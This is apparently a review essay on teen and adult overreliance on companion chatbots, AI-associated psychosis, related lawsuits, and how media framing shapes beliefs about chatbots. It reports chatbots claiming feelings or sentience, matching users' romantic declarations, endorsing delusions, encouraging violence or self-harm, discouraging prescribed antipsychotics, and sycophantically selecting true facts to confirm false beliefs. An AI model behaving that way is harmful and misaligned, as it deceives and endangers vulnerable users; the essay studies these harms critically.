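Some users call their own habit an addiction. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts about Character.AI by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. They often began by looking for support or writing stories for fun. Some then became strongly attached, lost sleep, fell behind at school and saw their friendships suffer. Their posts described all six features psychologists commonly use to identify a behavioural addiction: preoccupation, use of the activity to change one's mood, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse.

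The researchers found these posts by searching for words such as "addict", "craving" and "quit", and then coded them for the six features. Searching this way made them very likely to find signs of addiction. The posts show that the framework can describe what some teenagers go through, but not that this is typical of heavy Character.AI users.

Shen and colleagues searched more widely, in 14 Reddit communities, and analysed 334 posts and comments about addictive use of any chatbot. They trace the appeal to what they call the AI Genie, a chatbot's ability to give people exactly what they want for almost no effort. They distinguish three types of addiction:

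- **Escapist Roleplay**, in which people retreat into invented stories
- **Pseudosocial Companion**, in which the chatbot stands in for a friend or partner
- **Epistemic Rabbit Hole**, in which people keep asking questions and following up the answers

Only the second type clearly depends on a relationship. A student who stays up until three asking about black holes may not care whether the chatbot seems human, so making it seem less human might not help him. The types may also need different remedies. Based on users' own opinions about what helped, Shen and colleagues suggest that replacing the chatbot with another activity may work better for people caught up in roleplay. That seems plausible, since someone who misses the stories can read or write others more easily than someone who misses a partner can find a new one.

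Teenagers in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues described three main ways of stopping or cutting down. Some noticed the harm and decided to change, some became busier with friends and life offline, and some grew frustrated with the platform's restrictions. This frustration complicates the evidence on updates, because a change that one user mourns may help another stop or cut down. The researchers collected the posts before Character.AI restricted minors' chats, so they can't say which reaction to those restrictions was more common.

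A chatbot can also drive someone away by accident. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) summarises a post by someone who had depended on AI for about a year while isolated and under stress. The bot then wrote something so repellent that the user felt intense guilt and shame, and saw this as a possible turning point. Deliberately shocking users would be a poor treatment, since it might put another isolated person in danger.

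Quitting a chatbot often takes more than one attempt. Zhu and colleagues studied two Reddit communities, one for people who feel addicted to chatbots and one about the dangers of AI in general. They counted 176 posts mainly about addiction, dependency and the displacement of relationships, and 153 mainly about relapse, recovery and support. But people who quit easily have no reason to join a forum about quitting, so such forums make stopping look harder than it usually is.

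Forums also influence how people describe their experiences. A newcomer who has read 20 posts about relapse may use that word for reinstalling an app, when she might otherwise have said she was bored. Her account can still be accurate, and the word may help her notice a pattern. But similar wording in hundreds of posts is weaker evidence for a distinct addiction than hundreds of independent descriptions would be.

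### Users who keep their limits

People can use a chatbot heavily and have strong feelings about it without forgetting what it is. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Participants formed deep attachments but denied that the chatbot had "real" human qualities, a combination that the researchers call bounded personhood. Banks told Scientific American that the Soulmate users she questioned also had no illusion that the companion was a person, but regarded their feelings about the connection as real.

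Many people also limit how they use chatbots. Even Jessie's most effective reply kept people talking only briefly, and about a quarter of the Character.AI users surveyed again after a year had stopped using the chatbots.

However, limiting what one believes about a chatbot does not guarantee that one's feelings will stay limited, as the guilty teenagers and the grieving Soulmate users show. The people Manoli and colleagues interviewed were not always comfortable with the line they had drawn, and many struggled to reconcile their attachment with their view of what the chatbot was and with what others might think of it. The study recruited only current, heavy users, so it leaves out people who kept their limits by using a chatbot less and those who stopped because things had gone badly.

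## Clinical cases and the chat logs of people who were harmed

Some users stop keeping any boundaries with chatbots. A few have been admitted to psychiatric hospitals, and some have died. Chat logs, medical records and lawsuits document these cases in detail, but the records leave out the many people who used the same chatbots and came to no harm.

### Nineteen people's logs

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from a chatbot. Some volunteered through an online survey. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by AI, and journalists referred a few. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

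The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might write, such as a declaration of love. A language model then applied the codes to every message. In a test on 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

All 19 people expressed a bond with the chatbot, and all wrote as if it were sentient. Romantic interest appeared in every log, and 15 logs had at least five messages expressing it. In all but one log, the chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings or was conscious. One person began by asking for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another, who was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play one of the characters and fell in love. Like Joan, neither seems to have been looking for a companion at first.

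After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot did the same within three messages were 7.4 times the odds of finding such a message in any three messages from the same 19 logs. The odds that it claimed or implied sentience were 3.9 times as high as usual. If the usual chance of a romantic message were 30%, the odds would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 7.4 gives odds of 3.17, which is a probability of 76%, so romantic messages would be about two and a half times as common as usual. If the usual chance of claimed or implied sentience were also 30%, it would rise to 63%.

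Neither ratio compares these people with ordinary users or shows that the user's declaration produced the chatbot's reply. Romantic messages cluster together, so any three messages from a love scene will contain more affection than three from a discussion of physics. The chatbot may also have declared its love first.

Moore and colleagues also found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same relative position. A conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 left at its halfway point and one of 20 has only 10, whatever the middle message is about. The result therefore shows that romance tends to appear in long conversations, either because it prolongs them or because it takes time to develop.

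The logs can't show how often chatbots harm people, because the researchers included only logs with signs of delusion. Finding a bond in all 19 logs also doesn't show how likely people who feel a bond are to develop delusions. If a million people felt a bond with a chatbot and 100 of them developed delusions, researchers studying those 100 would find a bond in every case, even though the risk was one in 10,000. To find out whether a bond raises the risk, researchers would need logs from equally heavy users who came to no harm, and many of those logs would probably show a bond too.

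Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. In response to the 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%, although another passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement. All the figures for encouragement are unreliable, because when human raters checked ten replies that the labelling model had marked as enabling self-harm and ten marked as enabling violence, they agreed with only three of each.

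One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and threatened to kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and take revenge afterwards. One of the 19 people died by suicide.

### Does the chatbot lead or follow?

A chatbot that strengthened a user's delusions would be more to blame than one that only echoed them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same 19 people's logs to test whether the chatbots' earlier messages helped predict the users' later ones, beyond what the users' own earlier messages predicted. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, and users did so in 15.3% of theirs.

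In their statistical model, each delusional message gives later messages a push towards delusion, and the push fades with every turn. Pushes that arrive close together add up. The model measures them in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7:

| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves | Average over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
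| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot's replies. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two turns it was the stronger of the two.

On average, the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once it has written that a user has discovered a new branch of mathematics, for example, its later replies build on that claim. Making a chatbot less likely to agree with users might therefore not be enough, because it would also need to retract what it had already written. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing for this separately.

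The model fitted the logs much worse when it left out any influence from chatbot to user. This counts against the idea that the chatbots were only echoing users, but the evidence is about the order of events and doesn't prove cause. A man who was becoming manic might write excitedly for an hour before he wrote anything the classifier counted as delusional. If the chatbot picked up on his excitement before then, its replies would seem to lead him even though his illness was driving both.

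### What patients brought to the chatbot

Psychiatrists who write up a case can describe what a chat log leaves out, such as a patient's medical history, drug use and sleep. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis. UCSF (2026), where she was treated, says hers is probably the first case of AI-associated psychosis to be clinically described in a peer-reviewed journal.

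One woman had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, took a prescribed stimulant, and said she was prone to magical thinking. After losing a lot of sleep on call, she asked GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left a digital version of himself for her to find. The chatbot warned that it could never replace him. But she kept pressing it through another sleepless night, and it went on to describe emerging "digital resurrection tools" and told her she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in hospital, believing she could communicate with her brother.

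She recovered with antipsychotic medication and went home after a week. Three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and slept little while travelling, the delusions returned. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found much harder to manipulate, and the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues conclude from her logs that the chatbot helped to form the first delusions, but they accept that the second episode supports the view that the chatbot's role was more coincidental.

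*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes the closest case to entanglement, a 30-year-old software developer. She had no psychiatric history and did not misuse drugs, but she was lonely in her marriage, caring for a two-year-old who was often ill, and under pressure to return to a demanding job. She began using a chatbot occasionally for emotional support. Within months she was talking to it for several hours a day, often late at night, and speaking less to her husband.

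At first she felt better. Then she noticed that the replies were uncannily like what she wished her husband would say, and she became convinced that he was secretly writing them. Later she felt that the chatbot knew her thoughts before she typed them. Her symptoms faded over several weeks of treatment that included antipsychotic medication, more sleep, less chatbot use and psychotherapy. Treuer and Incze caution that a developing psychosis might itself have drawn her to the chatbot.

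*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who believed that his brain had been perfected and was linked to AI. He had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event and then slept for about five hours over six nights. He also had gambling debts and was still affected by a parent's death. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause.

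The chatbot could still have done harm without causing the illness. It gave the man some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan. But it also affirmed his grandiose beliefs, played down the possibility of mania, and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused the drug and said advice from a chatbot had influenced him. He later said he had become attached to the chatbot and dependent on its feedback, and had ignored his family, friends and doctors.

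In two other cases, it is even harder to separate the chatbot's part from the illness. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital after a week without sleep, with a low fever and confusion that came and went. Over the previous three months, a chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested she had supernatural powers. Fever and fluctuating confusion can point to a physical illness, so the chat log alone can't explain her condition. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man already in treatment for a first episode of psychosis. He was improving little and spent most evenings alone with an AI. This might have slowed his recovery, but his delusions had come first.

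Four of these five patients had slept very little. A chatbot that keeps someone talking until morning may be the reason she isn't sleeping, so lost sleep is not necessarily a rival explanation to the chatbot. Sleeplessness can also be an early sign of mania, in which case the illness may be keeping the conversation going.

### How often doctors see it

Doctors tend to publish striking cases, so case reports can't show how common the problem is. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, and judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis of 28, or about one in 7,700 of all the people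 whose records they searched.

The true number could be much higher, because patients were counted only if someone had recorded their chatbot use. The percentage would also be higher if calculated as a share of only the patients with psychosis, since most people in mental health care do not have it.

The researchers then judged what part the chatbot had played. It had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients, become the object of a delusion in six, and set off symptoms in three who had previously been healthy. One case fitted no category. Seventeen patients were in their first episode of psychosis, a larger share than among patients whose AI use was harmless. Early illness may make people more vulnerable to a chatbot, but doctors may also take a fuller history from someone who is ill for the first time.

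Moore and colleagues cite a Danish study of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have been harmful. That small number fits the experience of John Torous, a psychiatrist who treats psychosis. He expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026).

In 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These people showed signs of illness while using ChatGPT, but many of them would presumably have been ill without it. The estimate also depends on detecting something rare, so it has the same risk of false alarms as the company's count of attached users.

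### Deaths and lawsuits

The best-known cases became public through courts and newspapers. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) summarises four of them. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after intensive conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company that year in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach" over thousands of pages of conversation.

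Two of the cases involved violence against others. Jaswant Singh Chail tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II in 2021, after he described his plan to a Replika chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend and it called the plan "very wise". The exchange was part of the criminal case against him, *R v Chail* (2023), but it does not show that the chatbot's approval made him act. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself. According to press reports, ChatGPT had repeatedly affirmed his paranoid belief that she was poisoning him.

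In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven more suits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. A complaint presents one side's case, and that side chooses which messages to quote. The suits are evidence of what families believe happened, and sometimes of what a chatbot wrote, but their claims about cause are allegations rather than findings.

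A company could also bear responsibility without having caused an illness. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) compare chatbots with novels and video games. Unlike a novelist, a chatbot company can monitor conversations and change its product after release. They argue that this makes companies morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harm, even though companies can't fully control what their chatbots write.

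### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Nielsen and Osler list all four cases as prominent examples of "AI psychosis", yet their summaries of the Setzer and Raine cases mention no delusion. This illustrates one of their main objections to the label, that it covers too much. People have applied it to existing illnesses that got worse, to delusions that appeared for the first time, and to falling in love with a chatbot.

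They also doubt that the delusions are new, because a delusion's content can change while its form stays the same. Someone with schizophrenia and someone with Alzheimer's disease may both believe that the neighbours are spying on them, but they need different treatment. Replacing the neighbours with a chatbot changes only the content. Patients had delusions about machines long before computers existed. An account from 1810 describes a man who believed an "air loom" was influencing him.

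Their argument about cause is less convincing. They suggest that if chatbots could produce psychosis in people who were not already vulnerable, we might expect many more cases, given how many people use them. But a rare effect could easily go unnoticed. If chatbots caused psychosis in one in 100,000 users a year, there would be 8,000 cases a year among 800 million users. These would be spread so thinly across the world that a busy clinic might never see one, and the wave that Torous expected would not arrive.

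The cases differ in how much of the illness a chatbot could explain. The 19-year-old's delusions came first, so an AI could only have shaped or prolonged them. The cases of the software developer and the woman looking for her brother fit the idea that a chatbot can help trigger an illness in someone already under strain. Bergson and colleagues' three previously healthy patients come closest to cases in which a chatbot caused the illness outright, but medical notes can't establish whether these patients would otherwise have stayed well.

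Many researchers favour the explanation that the person and the product both contribute. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) treats the chatbot as a new source of stress acting on a predisposition to psychosis. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that users' vulnerabilities interact with sycophancy and false output. On this view, the chatbot may still have contributed even if the patient was already vulnerable.

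The neuropsychiatrist Amandeep Jutla puts more of the responsibility on design. In *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility*, Jutla (2026) responds to Pierre and colleagues' suggestion that teaching people about AI might help prevent such cases. He points out that their own patient already had a firm understanding of how language models work. He argues that a conversational interface is persuasive even to people who know better, and that companies' marketing encourages users to see chatbots as superhuman. He also told Live Science, for *Diagnostic dilemma*, that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause of the woman's psychosis.

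*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) gives some support to the idea that a chatbot can mislead users whose reasoning is sound. Its formal model simulates a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. A sycophantic chatbot can still make this user confident in a false belief, even if it reports only true facts, by selecting those that fit what the user already suspects. Preventing chatbots from inventing facts would therefore not be enough. The model doesn't include sleep loss or mania, so it explains how a false belief can grow but not how a person becomes psychotic.

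Nielsen and Osler object to the term "AI psychosis", but they also hold that chatbot design matters. They are concerned about "existential drift", in which a person's whole sense of what is real becomes more private while the chatbot's replies make it feel shared. They concede that the term has political uses, because it draws attention to what companies have built.

Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) note in *An Echo Chamber of One* that a new diagnosis could help doctors spot cases and researchers count them. But it could also lend false certainty to a pattern drawn mostly from anecdotes, stigmatise users, and hide other harms, such as endless reassurance-seeking in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. They prefer the term "AI-associated psychosis", which doesn't assume a cause. Either way, they want doctors to ask patients about chatbots as routinely as they ask about drugs,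 including whether the patient has named the chatbot and what happens when they stop using it.

### Attachment with and without delusion

People can become attached to a chatbot without having a delusion, which is a belief held despite clear evidence against it. Voinea and colleagues describe a woman, Ayrin, who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend named Leo. Like the Soulmate users, she didn't believe he was real, but she said he had real effects on her life.

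Believing that a chatbot is conscious isn't necessarily a delusion. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a YouGov poll from July 2026 in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults thought AI systems were already conscious, and psychiatrists don't normally count a belief as delusional if it is common in a person's culture. All 19 people in the log study wrote as if the chatbot were sentient, but that doesn't by itself show that they were ill. The logs also contain more worrying beliefs, such as having supernatural powers or being able to see into the future.

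Attachment and delusion can also overlap. In one of the three main themes that Au Yeung and colleagues describe, a person who is intensely dependent on a chatbot or in love with it becomes convinced that it feels the same way. The overlap was different for the software developer, who had come to rely on the chatbot for the understanding she missed in her marriage. Her delusion explained why it understood her so well.

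Dependence on a chatbot can look different from psychosis even when it is as severe. Some patients with psychosis feel that an outside force is controlling their thoughts against their will. In some of the chatbot cases, according to Au Yeung and colleagues, people gladly handed over their decisions and moral judgements. They also still wanted company, which some people with psychosis lose interest in, but they sought it from the chatbot. These contrasts rest partly on the researchers' impressions and have not yet been tested systematically.

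The difference between delusion and attachment matters for treatment. Shah and Morrin's patient recovered under a care plan that combined medication, sleep and therapy with a ban on using ChatGPT. For someone who is attached but not deluded, the same ban could take away a source of comfort without correcting any false belief. Attachment can also outlast a delusion. One of the 19 people in the log study told the chatbot that it was just an AI and might have lied, then added that a true friend wouldn't turn away after one fight.

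## How media framing may reinforce the bond

Most people have heard about chatbots before they use one. They may have seen headlines about machines that think, advertisements for an AI friend, or a stranger's screenshot of a chatbot professing fear. Some writers argue that such messages deepen dependence, especially among vulnerable people. Their argument has four links:

1. Media describe chatbots in human terms.
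2. These descriptions change what people believe about a chatbot and how they experience it.
3. The new beliefs make people rely on it more.
4. Vulnerable people are affected more than others.

The evidence for the first two links is much better than for the last two.

### Human words in print

*AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to measure how human a sentence makes a piece of software seem. The method blanks out the software's name and uses a small language model to estimate how likely different pronouns are to fill the gap. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of human pronouns, such as "he" and "she", to that of non-human ones, such as "it". For the sentence "The algorithm fooled the experts", if the model gave human pronouns a 30% chance and non-human ones 10%, the ratio would be 3 and the score about 1.1. A score of zero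 means both kinds fit equally well, and a negative score means the sentence makes the software seem more like a thing than a person.

The researchers applied this measure to the abstracts of more than 650,000 research papers published since 2007, and to 13,719 news headlines about some of those papers. The headlines made software seem more human than the abstracts did, with verbs such as "say", "hire", "beat" and "fool". The abstracts' scores rose over the years, but the headlines' did not rise significantly. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) found that sentences that make software sound human continued to spread in computer-science abstracts in 2023 and 2024.

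Most of this language still describes software as a thing. In a random sample that the AnthroScore team also checked by hand, the average score was −3.28, which corresponds to "it" being about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she". The headlines came only from articles that cited research, so they exclude advertisements and most features about people who fall in love with a chatbot.

For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Sentences that cast AI as a thinker or speaker fell from 3.22% of all sentences about AI to 2.33%. But coverage grew so much that the number of such sentences rose from 190 to 1,011, so someone who read the news in general would have met them far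 more often after the launch.

Before the launch, more than a fifth of these sentences repeated one cliché, that AI "thinks" a celebrity will look a certain way at 60. Afterwards, more of them reported what "AI said". Two people sorted samples of the sentences by how strongly they humanised AI, and agreed on only about six in ten. The one with a background in computer science tended to see ordinary technical terms where the social scientist saw human qualities. Readers probably differ in the same way, so these counts don't measure how many people took the words literally.

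Neither study set out to count labels such as "companion", which may matter more than verbs because they name a relationship. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, points out that Replika's maker markets the app as an "empathetic friend" that "cares", while one of its help pages says that Replika is not sentient. Peters calls this strategic pretence. The company benefits from suggesting that Replika cares and can withdraw the suggestion at once if anyone objects. Someone who downloads the app because of the advertisement has little reason to look for the help page.

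### What people hear beforehand

One experiment tested the second link by describing the same chatbot to people in different ways. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) asked 310 people to try a mental health support chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, the researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about their wellbeing, another that it had no motives, and a third that it was manipulative and would try to deceive them. Half of each group used a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and the other half a version of ELIZA.

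According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, researchers described the same chatbot differently to three groups. Among people told that it cared, 88% believed the description, compared with 79% of those told that it had no motives and only 44% of those told that it was manipulative. People told that it cared also rated its mental health advice more highly.

The description also affected the conversations. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more warmly, it replied more warmly, and the effect grew as the chat went on. The reverse happened with people who thought it was manipulative. For example, a user who expects kindness might thank the chatbot for listening, get a warm reply, and take it as evidence that the chatbot cares. A suspicious user could find support for his suspicion in the same way. "AI is a mirror," Pat Pataranutaporn told Scientific American. The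 effects were stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, which makes sense if they depend on how well the chatbot can follow a user's mood.

This is good evidence that describing a chatbot differently can change people's experience of it, but a newspaper's description would probably have less effect. Participants got theirs from the researchers just before the conversation, and it was about the particular chatbot they were going to use. Some may have reported what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. The paper's abstract also gives the main result for people who perceived a caring motive, rather than for everyone who was told of one. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, but the people who believed them may already have been more willing to trust a chatbot.

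Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, used messages more like those in the media. They showed 470 American adults one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text. Another presented them as tools and explained what they are good for. The third presented them as possible social companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities.

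People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. For emotional capacities, the averages were 2.15 and 1.62. The difference remained when the researchers left out the capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard. A second experiment nine months later, with 604 new participants, gave the same result. The video made people slightly less sure that language models lack feelings, but it convinced few that the models have any, since 2.15 is still close to the bottom of the scale.

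Changing only the wording seems to have less effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited published articles about language models or recommendation systems (software that suggests things to watch or buy) into two versions. For example, the articles said that nobody fully understood either how language models "think and make the decisions they do" or "the mechanisms behind them", depending on the version. The researchers asked 718 people for their views of AI before and after they read several pages of one version.

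Hou and colleagues used a statistical method that can support a finding of no effect as well as a finding of an effect. On 12 of 13 measures, the results favoured no difference between the versions, and the other was inconclusive. However, they asked about matters such as who is to blame for harm and whether AI will replace doctors. They did not ask whether a chatbot could care about someone, or whether the reader would confide in one.

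The two sets of results are compatible if people respond more to a text's claims than to its choice of verbs. The companion video explicitly said that a language model could be a social partner. If an editor removed every "ChatGPT says" from a feature about a woman whose chatbot loves her, the feature would still tell readers that a chatbot can love someone.

### From belief to reliance

People who see more of a mind in a chatbot do not always rely on it more. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked participants to rate a language model's mental capacities and then make decisions, which they could revise after seeing the model's advice. Participants who credited the model with more intelligence were more likely to take its advice. Colombatto and colleagues found strong evidence against any such link for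 consciousness. Participants who credited the model with more emotions and other experiences took its advice slightly less often.

These are correlations, so they don't show that the beliefs caused anyone to accept advice. If the beliefs did have that effect, a headline about an AI that outperforms doctors would increase reliance on advice more than one about an AI that feels. But a belief that the chatbot has feelings might matter more when people need comfort. A man stuck on a quiz question wants a source that knows the answer, but if he is lying awake after a quarrel with his son, he may want one that cares. The survey by Liu, Shih and colleagues can't settle this, because its questionnaires on human-likeness and dependence overlapped.

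In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, which tested reliance, participants answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of replies from a fictitious system called Theta. Half the replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One reply, for example, contained the claims that people can dive at a sunken city and that diving there is completely banned. Participants chose Theta's answer about 75% of the time. This rate did not differ significantly between the video groups, although the companion video had changed viewers' beliefs about language models.

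Working with Theta also weakened the companion message. Participants were assigned to rate language models either before or after answering the questions. Among those who had watched the companion video, the average rating for cognitive abilities was 5.83 before using Theta and 5.41 after. In the priming experiment, however, the effect of the description grew during the conversation. The likely reason is that Theta gave people contradictions, while GPT-3 could respond warmly to warm messages. Companion apps usually respond warmly too, so using one might strengthen a companion message.

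Even if every link in the chain holds, framing could have only a small effect on dependence, because the effect shrinks at each step. Suppose, with invented figures, that a companion message raises belief in a chatbot's feelings by 0.3 of a standard deviation, and that each standard deviation of belief raises dependence by 0.2. The message would then raise dependence by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 of a standard deviation. An experiment would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. Years of similar messages might have a much larger effect than one video. But even an effect of 0.06 could matter across hundreds of millions of users, and experiments like these could fail to detect it.

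### Are vulnerable people more affected?

Vulnerable people could be more dependent on chatbots without being more affected by media framing. Suppose lonely users score 30 out of 100 for dependence after reading an article that describes a chatbot as a tool, and 36 after reading one that describes it as a companion, while other users score 10 and 16. The lonely users are more dependent, but the companion article raises scores by six points in both groups. Evidence for the fourth link would have to show a larger increase among lonely users.

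The framing experiments compared descriptions of AI rather than kinds of people, so they provide no direct evidence on this. Chen et al. and Hou et al. both recruited general samples of American adults online.

Guingrich and Graziano's findings on wanting company, and Heng and Zhang's on attachment anxiety, give some reason to expect that media framing affects some people more than others. A message that presents a chatbot as a caring companion might appeal most to people who want company or are already inclined to think it has a mind.

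Media framing could have less effect on long-term users than on new ones. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for two years knows it better than a journalist does, and another article may not change her mind. If so, framing would matter most before a vulnerable person's first conversation, when she knows the chatbot only from other people's descriptions.

### Chatbots as awakened beings

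Some people present chatbots not only as companions but as beings that have become conscious. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said that the company's LaMDA model was a person. DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, cite his claim alongside a headline saying that a "stunning new AI" had supposedly achieved sentience. They also collected examples of human-sounding chatbot output, many from social media. In one, posted on X, Claude addressed people who doubted its inner experience "from the heart of my being".

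Readers of posts like this see only the chatbot's reply, without the messages that led up to it or the duller replies that the poster may have discarded. An influencer could ask a chatbot 20 times to confess that it is conscious and post the most moving answer. That answer could seem like testimony from the chatbot, but it would show what the model can write without establishing what it feels.

A follower who then opens a chatbot hoping to meet an awakened being is in a similar position to the people who were told that the chatbot cared. If the priming result extends to such hopes, she will write to it reverently, and it will tend to reply in the same style. She may then post her own screenshot, which gives other readers a reason to try the chatbot themselves.

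Peters warns against taking such posts at face value. The sentence "my chatbot is conscious" can express ten different attitudes, ranging from a company's pretence to a bizarre delusion, with playing along for fun and sincere belief in between. Members of a Replika forum might also say it to show loyalty to the group, much as partisans tell pollsters things they don't believe. Peters doesn't estimate how common each attitude is, so counting posts would be a poor way to estimate how many people believe in awakened chatbots. But a newcomer to the forum can't easily tell who is joking either, and may take a playful post as further evidence that chatbots are conscious.

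The same problem affects surveys. Peters suggests that some respondents may say chatbots are conscious because news stories so often describe them in psychological terms that this seems the expected answer. Media framing could then change what people tell researchers without changing what they believe. This could explain part of the companion video's effect.

### Could a false belief do some good?

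Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, warned in a 2025 essay about AI systems that seem conscious. Peters cites the essay among expert sources that see little or no evidence of consciousness in current chatbots. Peters also warns that people often confuse consciousness with the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, so those who believe chatbots are conscious may conclude that they need protection from harm, which could have large consequences for law and policy. The belief could affect users of companion apps more immediately, because someone who thinks her companion suffers when she leaves has a moral reason to stay.

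Yet Peters also argues that such a belief can sometimes do good, using the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's idea of epistemic innocence. An irrational belief is epistemically innocent if it significantly improves a person's ability to know or understand things, and if they couldn't get the same benefit from a less irrational belief available to them.

A widow in a nursing home might believe that her chatbot truly understands her, and so tell it about her life every day. Doing so could help her keep her memories and her sense of who she is. Giving up the belief might cause her more distress than she could bear, so in Bortolotti's sense the alternative is not available to her. Peters would not excuse a software developer who knows how chatbots work, or someone who could easily see friends but finds a chatbot more convenient.

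The argument is conceptual and includes no data on how often such benefits occur. Its weakest point is the second condition. The Soulmate users valued their companion without believing that it was a person. If the widow could get the same benefit by treating the chatbot as a kind of diary that answers, she would not need the false belief. Peters also accepts that the harms of a delusion may vastly outweigh its benefits. Still, the argument gives relatives a reason to find out how a belief may be helping someone before they try to talk her out of it.

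### Alarmed coverage and the cases it selects

News coverage more often presented AI as a danger after ChatGPT's launch. Ryazanov and colleagues had two people read samples of sentences that mentioned danger or risk. One reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the sentences from before the launch and 64% of those from after it. The other reader's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about particular abuses, such as fraud, and from vague warnings about AI in general. A few reports concerned the effects of chatbots on mental health.

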